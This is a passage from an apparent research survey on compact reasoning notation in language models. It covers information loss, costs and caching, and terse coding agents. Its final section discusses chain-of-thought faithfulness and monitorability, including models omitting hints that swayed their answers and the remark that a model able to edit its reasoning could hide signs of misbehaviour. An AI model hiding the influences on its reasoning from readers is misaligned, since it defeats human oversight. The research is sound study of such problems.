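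In *LightThinker++*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a clearer case of lost state. Their earlier system compressed each finished thought into a few special tokens and then discarded the original. On one GSM8K problem, the compressed version kept 4,000 and 24,000 but lost 8,000, which the model still needed. Their newer system writes a summary of each step and, unlike a prompted draft, keeps the full text in storage, so the model can reopen a step when the summary isn't enough. This raised average accuracy by 2.42% while cutting peak token use by 45%.

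Short reasoning also has less redundancy to protect it, since a five-line draft usually states each result only once. *SEER*, discussed earlier, had a language model summarise long traces and found that the summaries usually kept less than 10% of the tokens, though it warns that this doesn't show which tokens the original model needed. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) explains that long traces can lose so much because they repeat and rephrase the same essential steps, so if one copy disappears, another may survive. Models trained on short traces lost accuracy sooner as the researchers removed more tokens, because small errors grew along the chain.

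The way reasoning is cut also matters. *EPiC* (2025) compared two ways of halving the reasoning in training data and found that removing individual tokens from within steps worked worse than removing whole steps at random. Incomplete steps may be harder to learn from than missing ones, although this result, too, is about training.

### Labels, units and relations

The equation-only solution to the tank problem contains both 150 and 180 but doesn't show that 150 litres is the current volume and 180 the target. A model can usually work this out from the question when the solution is five lines long, but in a longer solution with several volumes, it could easily pick the wrong one. Gao and colleagues' test with random variable names also suggests that models make more mistakes when nothing indicates what each value means.

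Leaving units out of a compressed step can hide a mistake. If a pump moves 15 litres a minute for 6 hours, "15*6 = 90" looks fine, but writing "15 L/min * 6 h" shows that the units don't match and that the result is too small by a factor of 60. Sketch-of-Thought's prompt for calculations includes an instruction to label units for this reason, but one of its three exemplars works out a discount on a $120 product without using dollar signs. Models tend to copy exemplars, so this may weaken the instruction.

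Arrows cause a similar problem with relations. In Aytes and colleagues' examples, the same arrow has at least three meanings:

| Written step | Meaning of the arrow |
|---|---|
| #Seoul → #South Korea | is in |
| #South Korea → Won | has as currency |
| STEMI → ST-Elevation MI | stands for |

The words on either side of an arrow usually make its meaning clear, but "Company A → Company B" could mean that A owns B, supplies it or is suing it. A short label on the arrow would fix this and add only a token or two.

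The idea behind the majority proof also gives a simple test for lost information. If two questions have different answers but lead to the same notes, the notes have lost whatever separates them. Aytes and colleagues' example about the heart-attack treatment MONA fails this test. The notes contain the conclusion "Aspirin ∈ MONA" but not the patient's aspirin allergy. They could be identical for a patient allergic only to penicillin, but the answer would change from yes to no.

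The model still gets the right answer because the question mentions the allergy. The omission becomes dangerous when a reader, such as another model or a doctor reviewing the decision, has the notes but not the question. Aytes and colleagues advise caution with their method in healthcare and law.

### Exceptions, conditions and unstated premises

Leaving a small word out of a compressed step can reverse its conclusion. Suppose everyone on a team except Ben can work on Fridays. The note "team → Fridays" drops the exception and so implies that Ben is available. There is little direct evidence on how often compact notations cause this mistake. Beiser and colleagues found that models confused the two kinds of negation in one formal language, so even precise symbols don't guarantee correct use. Words such as "not", "except", "only" and "unless" are usually one token each, so omitting them saves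 little.

Conditions are easy to lose in the same way. A shop takes 10% off orders over £50, not counting delivery, and a customer orders goods for £48 with £5 delivery. From the note "over £50 → 10% off", a model might calculate 48 + 5 = 53 and then 53 × 0.9 = 47.70. The correct total is £53, because the goods alone don't qualify for the discount.

*LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark for logical reasoning, lists two such failures. One is ignoring an important fact or constraint. The other is drawing a conclusion from only some of the conditions it requires, such as concluding C from A when the rule needs both A and B. The models in these examples still reached the correct final answer, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Language models acting as judges also rejected some reasoning that was valid but compressed, so an automatic judge may mistake a harmless omission for an error.

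Formal systems tolerate missing information less well than language models do. In *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), when a language model's translation into logic left out a critical condition, the program ran out of premises and stopped early. Stopping early is inconvenient, but it shows that something is missing, whereas a language model without that condition can continue to a plausible answer.

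Even complete sentences leave some premises unstated. *VeriCoT* (2025), a method for checking reasoning with formal logic, looks for three kinds: details of the problem ("Charlie is Bob's son"), rules in a document (a child qualifies for benefits if under 21) and common sense (a father is a parent). When a step doesn't follow from the earlier statements, *VeriCoT* prompts a language model to supply the missing premises, then checks them for consistency. Compact notes would probably leave more premises for the checker to supply.

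In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both people and models found missing premises harder to spot than contradictions or invented facts. With a generic prompt, a model detected 31% of the omissions. When the prompt described the possible types of error, the model detected 79%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, it detected 90% but also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

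### Doubts and checks

A draft such as "founder → Cleisthenes" contains an answer but doesn't show how sure the model is. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked a reasoning model's answer and confidence as it worked on a question about ancient Athens. The answer was "Cleisthenes" throughout, but confidence rose when the model recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out.

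Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Six reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning training in 33 of 36 tests. On one set of trivia questions, GLM-4 and its reasoning version had almost the same accuracy, at 81.4% and 82.4%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.4 points for GLM-4 and 2.9 for the reasoning version.

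Removing alternatives and changes of direction from the reasoning made calibration clearly worse. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" had mixed effects. Asking a model to reason explicitly about its confidence helped only a little. So adding "80% sure" to a draft probably wouldn't make up for alternatives the model never considered.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on average, the calibration of reasoning models did not depend on whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because these models reason at length anyway. Neither of these papers tested drafts or symbols, so the effect of compact notation on calibration remains an open question.

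Checks are another obvious place to shorten reasoning, because they come after the model has written its answer. Wang and Reid's results suggest that some of these checks are worth keeping. *ExpThink* (2026), a training method for shorter reasoning, seems to suggest otherwise, since it reduced words such as "Wait" and "But" by 78.8% while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. However, these words are only a rough sign of checking, because a model can write "Wait" without checking anything, or substitute its answer back into an equation without writing "Wait".

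Models' own checks are also unreliable. *ARBOR* (2026) examined long traces from Qwen3-8B and found that the model's checks caught fewer than a third of the steps that could not follow from what it had already established. The model also sometimes rejected a workable approach by mistake and rarely returned to it. This wasted tokens more often than it prevented a correct answer. Removing all checks may therefore do less harm than it seems, particularly when many of them repeat a correct calculation.

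A compact notation can also keep the useful ones. For the tank problem, a single line confirms that three minutes of refilling reaches the target:

```
check: 150 + 10*3 = 180
```

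## What compact notation saves in money and time

Halving the length of the reasoning usually cuts the bill by less than half, because the user also pays for the question, the instructions and any exemplars, and often for hidden reasoning that a request for brevity may not shorten.

### The cost of a request

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes:

```
Cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price
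```

GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the same prices for Claude Fable 5.2. On both models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

This ratio matters because drafts work much better with exemplars, which add input. Suppose a user has been sending questions like the tank problem without exemplars and getting answers in full sentences. Switching to drafts shortens each answer from about 95 tokens to 45, but eight exemplars of 100 tokens each add 800 input tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, the shorter answer saves $0.0020. At $8 per million input tokens, the exemplars cost $0.0064, more than three times the saving.

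The exemplars pay for themselves only if they are short enough:

```
Break-even length = output tokens saved × output price / input price
                  = 50 × 40 / 8
                  = 250 tokens
```

That is enough for two exemplars, and the limit rises as drafts save more tokens. In Xu and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, GPT-4o's answers averaged 278 tokens when it wrote full sentences without exemplars and 44 when it wrote drafts with them. At today's prices, saving those 234 tokens would pay for 1,170 tokens of exemplars. A user who already includes free-form exemplars has no break-even point, because replacing them with drafts shortens both the prompt and the answer.

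### Prompt caching

Prompt caching makes exemplars cheaper to reuse. The provider stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and charges much less when a later request begins with exactly the same text. On GPT-6.2 Astra, storing the text costs $10 per million tokens and each reuse costs $0.40 per million. Once the text is in the cache, saving 50 output tokens covers the cost of reusing 5,000 tokens of exemplars. On Claude Fable 5.2, where reuse costs $0.20 per million, the same saving covers 10,000 tokens.

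But very short prompts don't qualify. OpenAI requires at least 1,024 tokens on its recent models, so 800 tokens of exemplars would miss the discount, while Claude Fable 5.2 requires only 512. A user of GPT-6.2 Astra can get around this by adding exemplars until the prompt is long enough. These are the costs for 1,000 questions, ignoring the questions themselves:

| Exemplars | Cost of exemplars | Saved on output | Net saving |
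|---|---|---|---|
| 800 tokens, no caching | $6.40 | $2.00 | −$4.40 |
| 1,024 tokens, cached on GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.42 | $2.00 | $1.58 |
| 800 tokens, cached on Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.17 | $2.00 | $1.83 |

So the longer prompt is much cheaper than the shorter one. OpenAI gives a formula for when such padding saves money. At GPT-6.2 Astra's cache prices, padding saves money over ten requests if the repeated text is longer than about 174 tokens.

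The cached figures are for a steady stream of questions. By default, Claude's cache expires after five minutes without use, and OpenAI guarantees only 30 minutes. Someone who asks one question an hour would pay to store the exemplars every time. On Claude Fable 5.2, the exemplars here begin to recover their cost at the fifth question.

All these calculations assume that the model's entire output is visible, as it was with GPT-4o. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can also reason without showing it, and the savings would be different if the drafts changed the amount of hidden reasoning.

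### Symbols that cost more than words

Some symbols take more tokens than words do. Byte-level tokenizers, a common kind, start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge sequences that appear often in a large sample of text. An English letter takes one byte, Ω takes two, → and ∈ take three, and most emoji take four. Frequent symbols usually have their own token, but a rare one can take as many tokens as it has bytes. An unusual arrow could take three tokens, while the word "then" takes one.

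Punctuation inside words can have a similar effect. "Clotting" usually follows a space in ordinary text, so a tokenizer is more likely to have learned it in that form than after an underscore, as in Sketch-of-Thought's "#blood_clotting". Lee and colleagues' test of abbreviations suggested that dropping vowels causes the same problem.

A notation that saves tokens on one model may not on another, so designers should count tokens with the tokenizer of the model that will use it. Ramji and colleagues avoided the problem by adding each of their 64 symbols to the vocabulary as a single token, but that requires training the model.

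### Why output dominates delay

The model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel, because they all exist already, but it has to generate output tokens one after another. The time a user waits is roughly:

```
Delay = time to first token + output tokens × time per output token
```

Pei and colleagues use this split to justify counting only generated tokens when they compare notations, since the second term is usually larger when answers are long. In older figures from Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, the first output token for a 10,000-token prompt arrived after 1.6 seconds, or 1.1 seconds when the prompt was cached. GPT-4o's response times in Xu and colleagues' tests imply that it generated about 50 tokens a second, so processing 10,000 uncached tokens took about as long as generating 80. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different companies' models.

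Processing 10,000 uncached input tokens costs as much as generating 2,000 output tokens but takes much less time. The 800 tokens of exemplars that cost more than they saved without caching would therefore still cut almost a second from each answer at GPT-4o's speed.

### Routers and retries

Choosing between notations adds some cost and delay. The classifier in Sketch-of-Thought adds little of either because it generates no text. Pei and colleagues' router generates a plan, which must be finished before any answer can begin. For a vote among three notations, the user pays for the plan and three answers.

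The notation cards also add input tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, reading a 2,000-token card costs as much as writing 400 tokens. On GSM8K, the invented notations saved Qwen3-8B 154 output tokens per question, enough to offset the cost of only 770 tokens of card. With GPT-6.2 Astra's discount for cached text, the 2,000-token card would cost the same as 20 output tokens. Pei and colleagues suggest placing the cards in a fixed part of the prompt so that they can be cached.

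Wrong answers also cost money, so Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, divide the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. With exemplars, GPT-4o averaged 44 tokens per GSM8K question when it reasoned in drafts, and got 8.9% wrong. If a perfect checker caught every wrong answer and GPT-4o redid those questions in full sentences, at 205 tokens each, the average would rise to 62 tokens. That is still 70% less than using full sentences for every question.

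Most users have no such checker. For every 1,000 questions, using drafts instead of full sentences would save them $6.44 at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price but produce 43 more wrong answers. Saving 15 cents per additional mistake may be acceptable for sorting product reviews but not for calculating someone's tax.

### Terse prompts and terse answers

Some users write to models in a clipped "caveman" style to save money. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested whether it matters if the question or the answer is clipped. The study used eight models and 11,465 questions from five datasets: GSM8K, the yes-or-no reading questions of BoolQ, and three multiple-choice sets on science and common sense. Each model answered every question at five levels of clipping, applied to the question in one condition and to the answer in the other.

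To shorten the questions, a program deleted words by part of speech. To shorten the answers, the prompt told the model which kinds of words to avoid and left the question intact. These are the GSM8K scores for three commercial models with shortened answers:

| What the answer may contain | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 91.5% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| No articles, prepositions or conjunctions | 95.6% | 96.3% | 97.4% |
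| Only nouns, verbs, numbers and symbols | 93.4% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Only nouns, numbers and symbols | 88.9% | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| At most 15 tokens | 57.5% | 69.2% | 38.5% |

With little loss, these models could leave out most of the grammar in their reasoning, but not most of the steps. Leaving out grammar lowered the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, much more, from 82.4% to 72.3% without function words and to 46.9% with only nouns, verbs, numbers and symbols.

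Terse answers at the second level, called telegraphic, cut the cost of using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 on average. The largest saving was on easy science questions, where GPT-4o's cost fell by a factor of about three. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's cost halved. At typical commercial prices, the cost of the four open models would also have fallen, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.5.

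Terse questions had the opposite effect. At the telegraphic level, they saved between 15 and 16 input tokens on each commercial model. These are the average changes in cost and output across the five datasets:

| Model | Change in cost | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +15.4% | +18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +5.1% | +12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +3.1% | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o | −2.6% | +0.1 |

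Three of the four models wrote noticeably more when the question was clipped, and the extra output cost more than the deleted words saved. On the worst dataset, cost rose by 80%. Adeyemi and colleagues' abstract gives the average rise as about 15%, but that figure is for GPT-5.4 alone, and the average for the four models is about 5%.

Clipping the question is also riskier than having the model write tersely, because the model cannot look back at the full question to recover what the user left out. In the tank problem, the filter would delete "until" from "until it is three-quarters full", removing the condition that ends the refill.

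### Limits and marking in CAVEWOMAN

Adeyemi and colleagues varied the output limit as well as the wording across the five levels, capping answers at 400 tokens for the first level and then 300, 200, 150 and 20. The caps applied even when only the question was shortened and the prompt didn't ask for a short answer. On one common-sense dataset, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to shortened questions averaged 181 tokens under the 200-token cap, 147 under the 150-token cap and exactly 20 under the 20-token cap. Most answers under the two lowest caps must have been cut off, so the drops in accuracy and cost at those levels don't show how well the model understood the shortened questions.

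The caps matter less for the main result on terse answers, because at the telegraphic level only 0.9% of GPT-4o's answers and 7.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's reached the 300-token limit.

Marking was another problem because a program searched each response for the answer and counted a failed search as a mistake. On the science and engineering questions, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy apparently rose from 36.5% to 71.9% when it wrote tersely, but the program found an answer in only 49% of its full-sentence responses, compared with 88% of its terse ones. Some of the full-sentence responses probably reached the 400-token cap before giving the answer, which belonged on the last line. Adeyemi and colleagues recognise that such gains come from easier marking and exclude them from their claims.

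The same problem affects the results for terse questions, where the prompt didn't specify the form of the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.0% on the common-sense questions in that test, even with the full question, and the program found an answer in under 4% of its responses. It scored 88.2% in the other condition. GPT-4o's scores on GSM8K are more believable because they started at 89.8%. They fell to 74.4% when the question became telegraphic.

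Part of the saving also comes from dropping the reasoning altogether rather than from writing it in a compact notation. In one printed example, a model's full response explains why a passage shows that a Harry Potter ride is a roller coaster, while its telegraphic response is "Yes", followed by the answer line.

### Correct answers that no longer match the usual text

Adeyemi and colleagues also compared each terse response with the same model's full-sentence response. A second model judged whether each text entailed the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be too. Across six models, 51.9% of telegraphic responses were correct but failed this test. The paper classes all six as non-reasoning models, although GPT-5.4 does reason without showing it.

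This figure doesn't measure faithfulness, which is whether the written steps reflect what determined the answer. The test compares two texts without examining how the model reached either answer. "Yes" doesn't entail a paragraph about a roller coaster, so the terse response fails even if the model used the same evidence both times. Two explanations could also match and both be unfaithful.

To rule out length as the cause, Adeyemi and colleagues cut each full response to the length of the terse one and repeated the test. The rate rose to 80.4%, which they take as evidence that length is not the cause. But cutting a worked solution in half usually removes its conclusion, so the remaining text can't entail the answer. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, the rate rose from 18.3% to 92.0%, which seems much more likely to reflect missing conclusions than different reasoning.

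They also did not measure how often two full-sentence responses to the same question would fail the test. Only 11.4% of terse responses were correct but failed a looser check, in which the response only had to entail the correct answer. The 51.9% is still useful to anyone who keeps responses as records, because it measures how often a correct terse response omits something in the full one or says something different.

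### The bill for hidden reasoning

Terse answers made every commercial model tested cheaper overall except GPT-5.4, which cost less on only two of the five datasets. When it answered BoolQ questions in full sentences, its visible responses averaged about 56 tokens, but OpenAI billed for about 198 because the other 142 were hidden reasoning. Even deleting the entire visible response would have cut the output bill by only 28%, and the telegraphic instructions added about 105 input tokens to every request. Adeyemi and colleagues list the model's identifier as gpt-5-2025-08-07, so they may have tested the original GPT-5.

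Output caps cause a different problem for models that reason at length. Such a model can use its whole allowance on reasoning and return no visible text, and the user would still pay for the full allowance. Adeyemi and colleagues excluded Kimi-K2.6 because this happened on at least 99% of questions when they gave it terse instructions.

An instruction about style could still save money if it shortened the reasoning itself. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested six open models, whose reasoning traces are visible, on the same 300 benchmark questions that Yakovleva and colleagues later used. The models followed instructions about the reasoning in 15.6% of traces and instructions about the visible answer in 57.3% of responses. When asked to add 10 and 5 while reasoning in fewer than five words, DeepSeek-R1 used more than that just to restate the instruction.

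Compliance depended on the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but no model kept its reasoning in capitals. When Kwon and colleagues told the models they had failed and let them try again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average, and the gain was especially large for word limits. However, a second attempt also costs money, and it may have been shorter only because the model had its first answer in context.

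*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) also reports low compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions such as reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome" only 5% of the time. The paper describes poor control as reassuring, because a model that could edit its reasoning on request might also be able to hide signs of misbehaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026) investigates the causes of this low compliance in models such as GLM-5.2. Its main tests use eight instructions, including writing in Spanish and numbering each sentence, but none that limits length. So apart from the word limits in *ReasonIF*, the evidence that a request for drafts would not affect the reasoning is mostly indirect.

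### Effort settings

Many providers offer a more direct control. Developers can set GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort to low, medium, high, xhigh or max, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI says in its pricing notes that the price per token is the same at every level in ChatGPT Work and Codex, so any saving comes from using fewer tokens. Unlike a request for five-word steps, the setting is designed to change how much the model reasons, but it doesn't let the user choose the notation or which intermediate results to keep.

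In a post on X, Martin wrote that Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort on a coding benchmark, for a third of the cost. Because the model and the effort level both changed, we can't tell how much of the saving came from lower effort. Martin also advised users to remove scratchpad instructions and old exemplars from their prompts, but Chain of Draft relies on both.

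Anthropic warns that changing the effort setting partway through a conversation can invalidate the cached text, requiring the user to pay to process it again. With OpenAI's newer models, users can change the effort by adding an item at the end of the conversation, which keeps the earlier text in the cache.

None of these sources compares a terse prompt with a lower effort setting on the same model and questions. For a model with long hidden reasoning, lowering the effort setting is the more promising option to try first, because it affects the hidden reasoning, which makes up most of the output.

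### A terse coding agent

Saving money by writing less is harder with coding agents. Caveman, an add-on that makes these agents drop filler words, is advertised as cutting output tokens by 65%. In July 2026, JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* tested it with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 5. Each task ran once with the add-on and once without, and automatic tests scored the results.

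Over 82 paired tasks, output fell from 592,000 tokens to 542,000, a saving of 8.5%. JetBrains explains that an agent's output is mostly code, commands and tool calls, which Caveman deliberately leaves unchanged, so it shortens only the commentary between them. JetBrains also forced the add-on to stay active, so normal use should save no more than this. An initial run on ten tasks saved 29.5%, but this fell to 6.7% when JetBrains repeated those tasks three times.

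The terse agent showed no detectable loss of quality. It scored higher on 8 tasks, lower on 10 and the same on 64. A standard statistical test would have detected an effect only if one agent had scored higher on at least 14 of the 18 tasks where the scores differed, so a small loss remains possible.

The effect on cost was harder to measure. The terse runs cost $40.60 in total and the normal runs $36.39, because one task cost $8.29 with the Caveman add-on and $0.33 without it. Without that task, the terse runs were about 10% cheaper. JetBrains had seen the same task become expensive in a normal run too, so Caveman probably didn't cause the high cost.

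Weinberger and Hozez's breakdown of Claude Code bills suggests that even 10% may be more than terse writing can save by itself. They attribute the cost of 1,212 sessions as follows:

| Part of the session | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | 74.7% |
| Hidden reasoning and unexplained costs | 19.4% |
| Results returned by tools | 3.3% |
| Commands the model sends to tools | 1.4% |
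| Files the model retrieves | 0.8% |
| Conversation text | 0.5% |

The system prompt and tool definitions cost so much because the agent resends them every turn, though caching makes each repetition cheap. If JetBrains' sessions had a similar breakdown, removing every word of commentary would have saved less than 1%, and the rest of the 10% saving must have come from shorter hidden reasoning, fewer turns or chance. But their breakdown may have been different, since JetBrains used another model and set its effort to low.

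Cutting what the agent reads can backfire, as it did with clipped questions in CAVEWOMAN. The most aggressive tool that Weinberger and Hozez tested removed 38.4% of the text returned by other tools, but the average bill rose by 6.8%. When the agent lacked something it needed, it sometimes searched again or took extra turns, and each extra turn meant paying for the whole context again.

Text that the agent writes early costs more than its output price, because the model has to read it again on later turns. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a million tokens of commentary cost $40 to write, $10 to store in the cache on the next turn and $0.20 on each turn after that. Over 20 later turns, that comes to $53.80, about a third more than the output price alone. Terse commentary therefore saves slightly more in a long session, but agents usually write too little commentary for this to affect the bill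 much.

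## Whether compact steps show how the answer was reached

People read a model's written steps to check its answer or to find out what influenced it. They need steps that are correct and readable. They also need steps that are faithful, meaning that the steps reflect what determined the answer. Steps can have some of these properties without the others, as four cases from earlier sections show:

| Case | Correct? | Readable? | Faithful? |
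|---|---|---|---|
| Denser's explanation of an integral | Yes | Yes | No, it describes a calculation missing from the dense steps |
| Invented notation on the seating problem | No | Yes | No, the steps lead to a different answer from the model's |
| Abstract tokens learned in training | Can't tell | No | Partly, since shuffling them lowers accuracy |
| A program that misreads the tank problem | No | Yes | Yes, the interpreter computed 18 from it |

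*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning steps as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through them. When the prompt influences the answer directly, the steps can look plausible without having contributed to the answer. Monitorability is a narrower property, which is how well a reader of the steps can detect one particular influence, such as an opinion the user has expressed.

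### Can a person follow the steps?

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. A language model scores each from 0 to 4. When the researchers deleted an important step, coverage fell but legibility often stayed high.

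On this scale, the five separate equations for the tank problem should score well for coverage and slightly lower for legibility, because the volumes are unlabeled. The single 20-token equation is about as legible, but the reader has to work out the intermediate results. A solution written in Chinese to an English question scores low for legibility, however complete it is, because the scale requires the solution to be in the language of the prompt.

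Emmons and colleagues scored only ordinary long reasoning. On hard problems they had solved, five reasoning models averaged 97% to almost 100% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. Traces that lost marks for legibility usually did so because of repetition or a convoluted structure, which shorter steps might fix.

A notation that a model reads accurately can still be hard for people to understand. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), models compressed long passages into a mixture of abbreviations, symbols, emojis and words from several languages. University students answered questions less accurately from the compressed text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high. The comparison used only ten passages, and these were reading texts rather than reasoning steps, but the result is a reason to be careful about letting a language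 model judge whether people can read a notation.

Other models can also struggle with compressed text. On 214 questions, a DeepSeek model scored 94.4% with the original passages, 90.2% with GPT-5.4's compressed versions and 69.6% with Kimi's. Some models compressed more heavily than others, which may explain part of the gap.

### Four tests of faithfulness

Nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it directly with the written steps. Researchers therefore change the steps and watch what happens to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four such tests:

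- Early answering cuts the steps short and has the model answer from what remains. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before writing the rest.
- Adding mistakes puts an error into one step and lets the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its steps.
- Paraphrasing rewords the steps. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information that a reader couldn't see.
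- Filler replaces the steps with dots. If accuracy holds up, the model may have needed only the extra computation.

Lanham and colleagues illustrate the tests with a compact chain, "5! = 1x2x3x4x5" followed by "1x2x3x4x5 = 120". If 120 is replaced with 100, a model that relies on its steps answers 100.

Their main experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The steps averaged four sentences. These are the results for four of the sets, where a score of 0 means that the change to the steps never altered the answer:

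| Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its steps for algebra problems and hardly at all for easy science questions. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy on almost all the tasks, and using dots in place of the steps gave no benefit.

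Larger models relied on their steps less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. A model that can already answer a question needs its steps less. Current models are far more capable than either, so many questions that needed written steps in 2023 no longer do.

### Why short notation is harder to test

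These tests reveal little about a 40-token draft. "#Seoul → #South Korea → Won" has one intermediate fact, so there is almost nowhere to cut it. The equations for the tank problem can be cut in more places, but removing the last one, "30/10 = 3", is not very informative. Most models can divide 30 by 10 without writing it down, so they would still answer 3. Under the test, the unchanged answer would suggest that the steps didn't matter, even though the model needed the 30.

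The last step also tends to contain the answer. If we change it to "30/10 = 5" and the model answers 5, we have learned only that it copied the last number. Lanham and colleagues had the same problem with full sentences. The final steps almost always stated the answer, so they reworded only the beginning of each chain. A very short chain may have no earlier steps to reword. Equations also have few alternative wordings, and translating an invented symbol into English makes the steps longer as well as changing their wording.

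An early mistake is more informative. If the first equation is "15*6 = 80", a model that follows its steps should end with 2 minutes instead of 3. But the model may correct the error, since a bare equation is easy to check, and its answer would then stay the same even though it took the steps into account.

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading steps into models' "drafts", which are long reasoning traces rather than five-word steps, on graduate-level science questions. They counted explicit corrections of these steps as faithful. QwQ-32B, the best of six models, responded faithfully 58% of the time. When the inserted step relabelled the answer options, its rate was 69% if the step looked like a change of mind and 40% if it looked like ordinary progress. Most compact steps look like ordinary progress,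 so readers shouldn't assume that a model will act on every line it writes.

Whether a model's answer depends on its written steps can have more to do with the task than with the notation. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on sport questions and on GSM8K, with the same five-word limit on drafts. Each sport question has two possible answers, so if a draft changed the answer, GPT-4o was wrong either with the draft or without it. Its error rates with and without drafts add up to 11.7%, so drafts can have changed at most that share of its sport answers. On GSM8K, drafts raised its accuracy by 37.8 points, so they must have changed at least that share. Deleting the drafts would therefore probably leave most sport answers the same but change many GSM8K answers.

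### Hints that the steps leave out

Another common test adds a misleading hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, its steps count as faithful only if they mention the hint. Compact notation is at a disadvantage here because a list of equations has no natural place to mention it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that leaving out a hint can make the steps incomplete without making them unfaithful. In tests on three small models, at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test. But replacing the failed explanations with dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one model. In those cases, the model had used the steps even though they didn't mention the hint. The paper also found that a hint can act through the steps without appearing in them, for example by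 changing which facts the model writes down.

Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to almost 90% for Gemma-3-4B, but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. With hints hidden in metadata or formatting, sampling more explanations hardly raised this chance. They attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits, but they varied the number of explanations, not their length. A mention of the hint in another explanation also doesn't help a user who reads only one.

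Across models, the length of the reasoning doesn't predict well whether a model will acknowledge a hint that changed its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave hints to 12 open reasoning models and examined the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest reasoning, with a median of 951 tokens, and acknowledged the hint in 84.9% of cases. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged it in 56.9%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how shortening one model's reasoning would affect how often it acknowledges hints.

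Whether the reader looked at the reasoning trace or the visible answer made a bigger difference. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) estimates that someone reading only the visible answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledges a hint's influence in its trace.

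A reasoning model may show the user a few short equations after a long hidden trace. These equations are part of the visible answer, so they may omit an influence mentioned in the trace, and asking for longer visible steps wouldn't necessarily reveal it. The trace doesn't fully show how the model reached its answer either. Xiong and colleagues found that models often kept reasoning after the trace ended and gave an answer that didn't match its conclusion.

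### How little is known about prompted notation

No published study appears to run these tests on models prompted to write five-word drafts, sketches or symbols. CAVEWOMAN covers a similar subject, but it compares the text of terse and full responses without testing what determined the answers. Wang and Reid inserted errors into short worked steps, but they had supplied those steps to the models.

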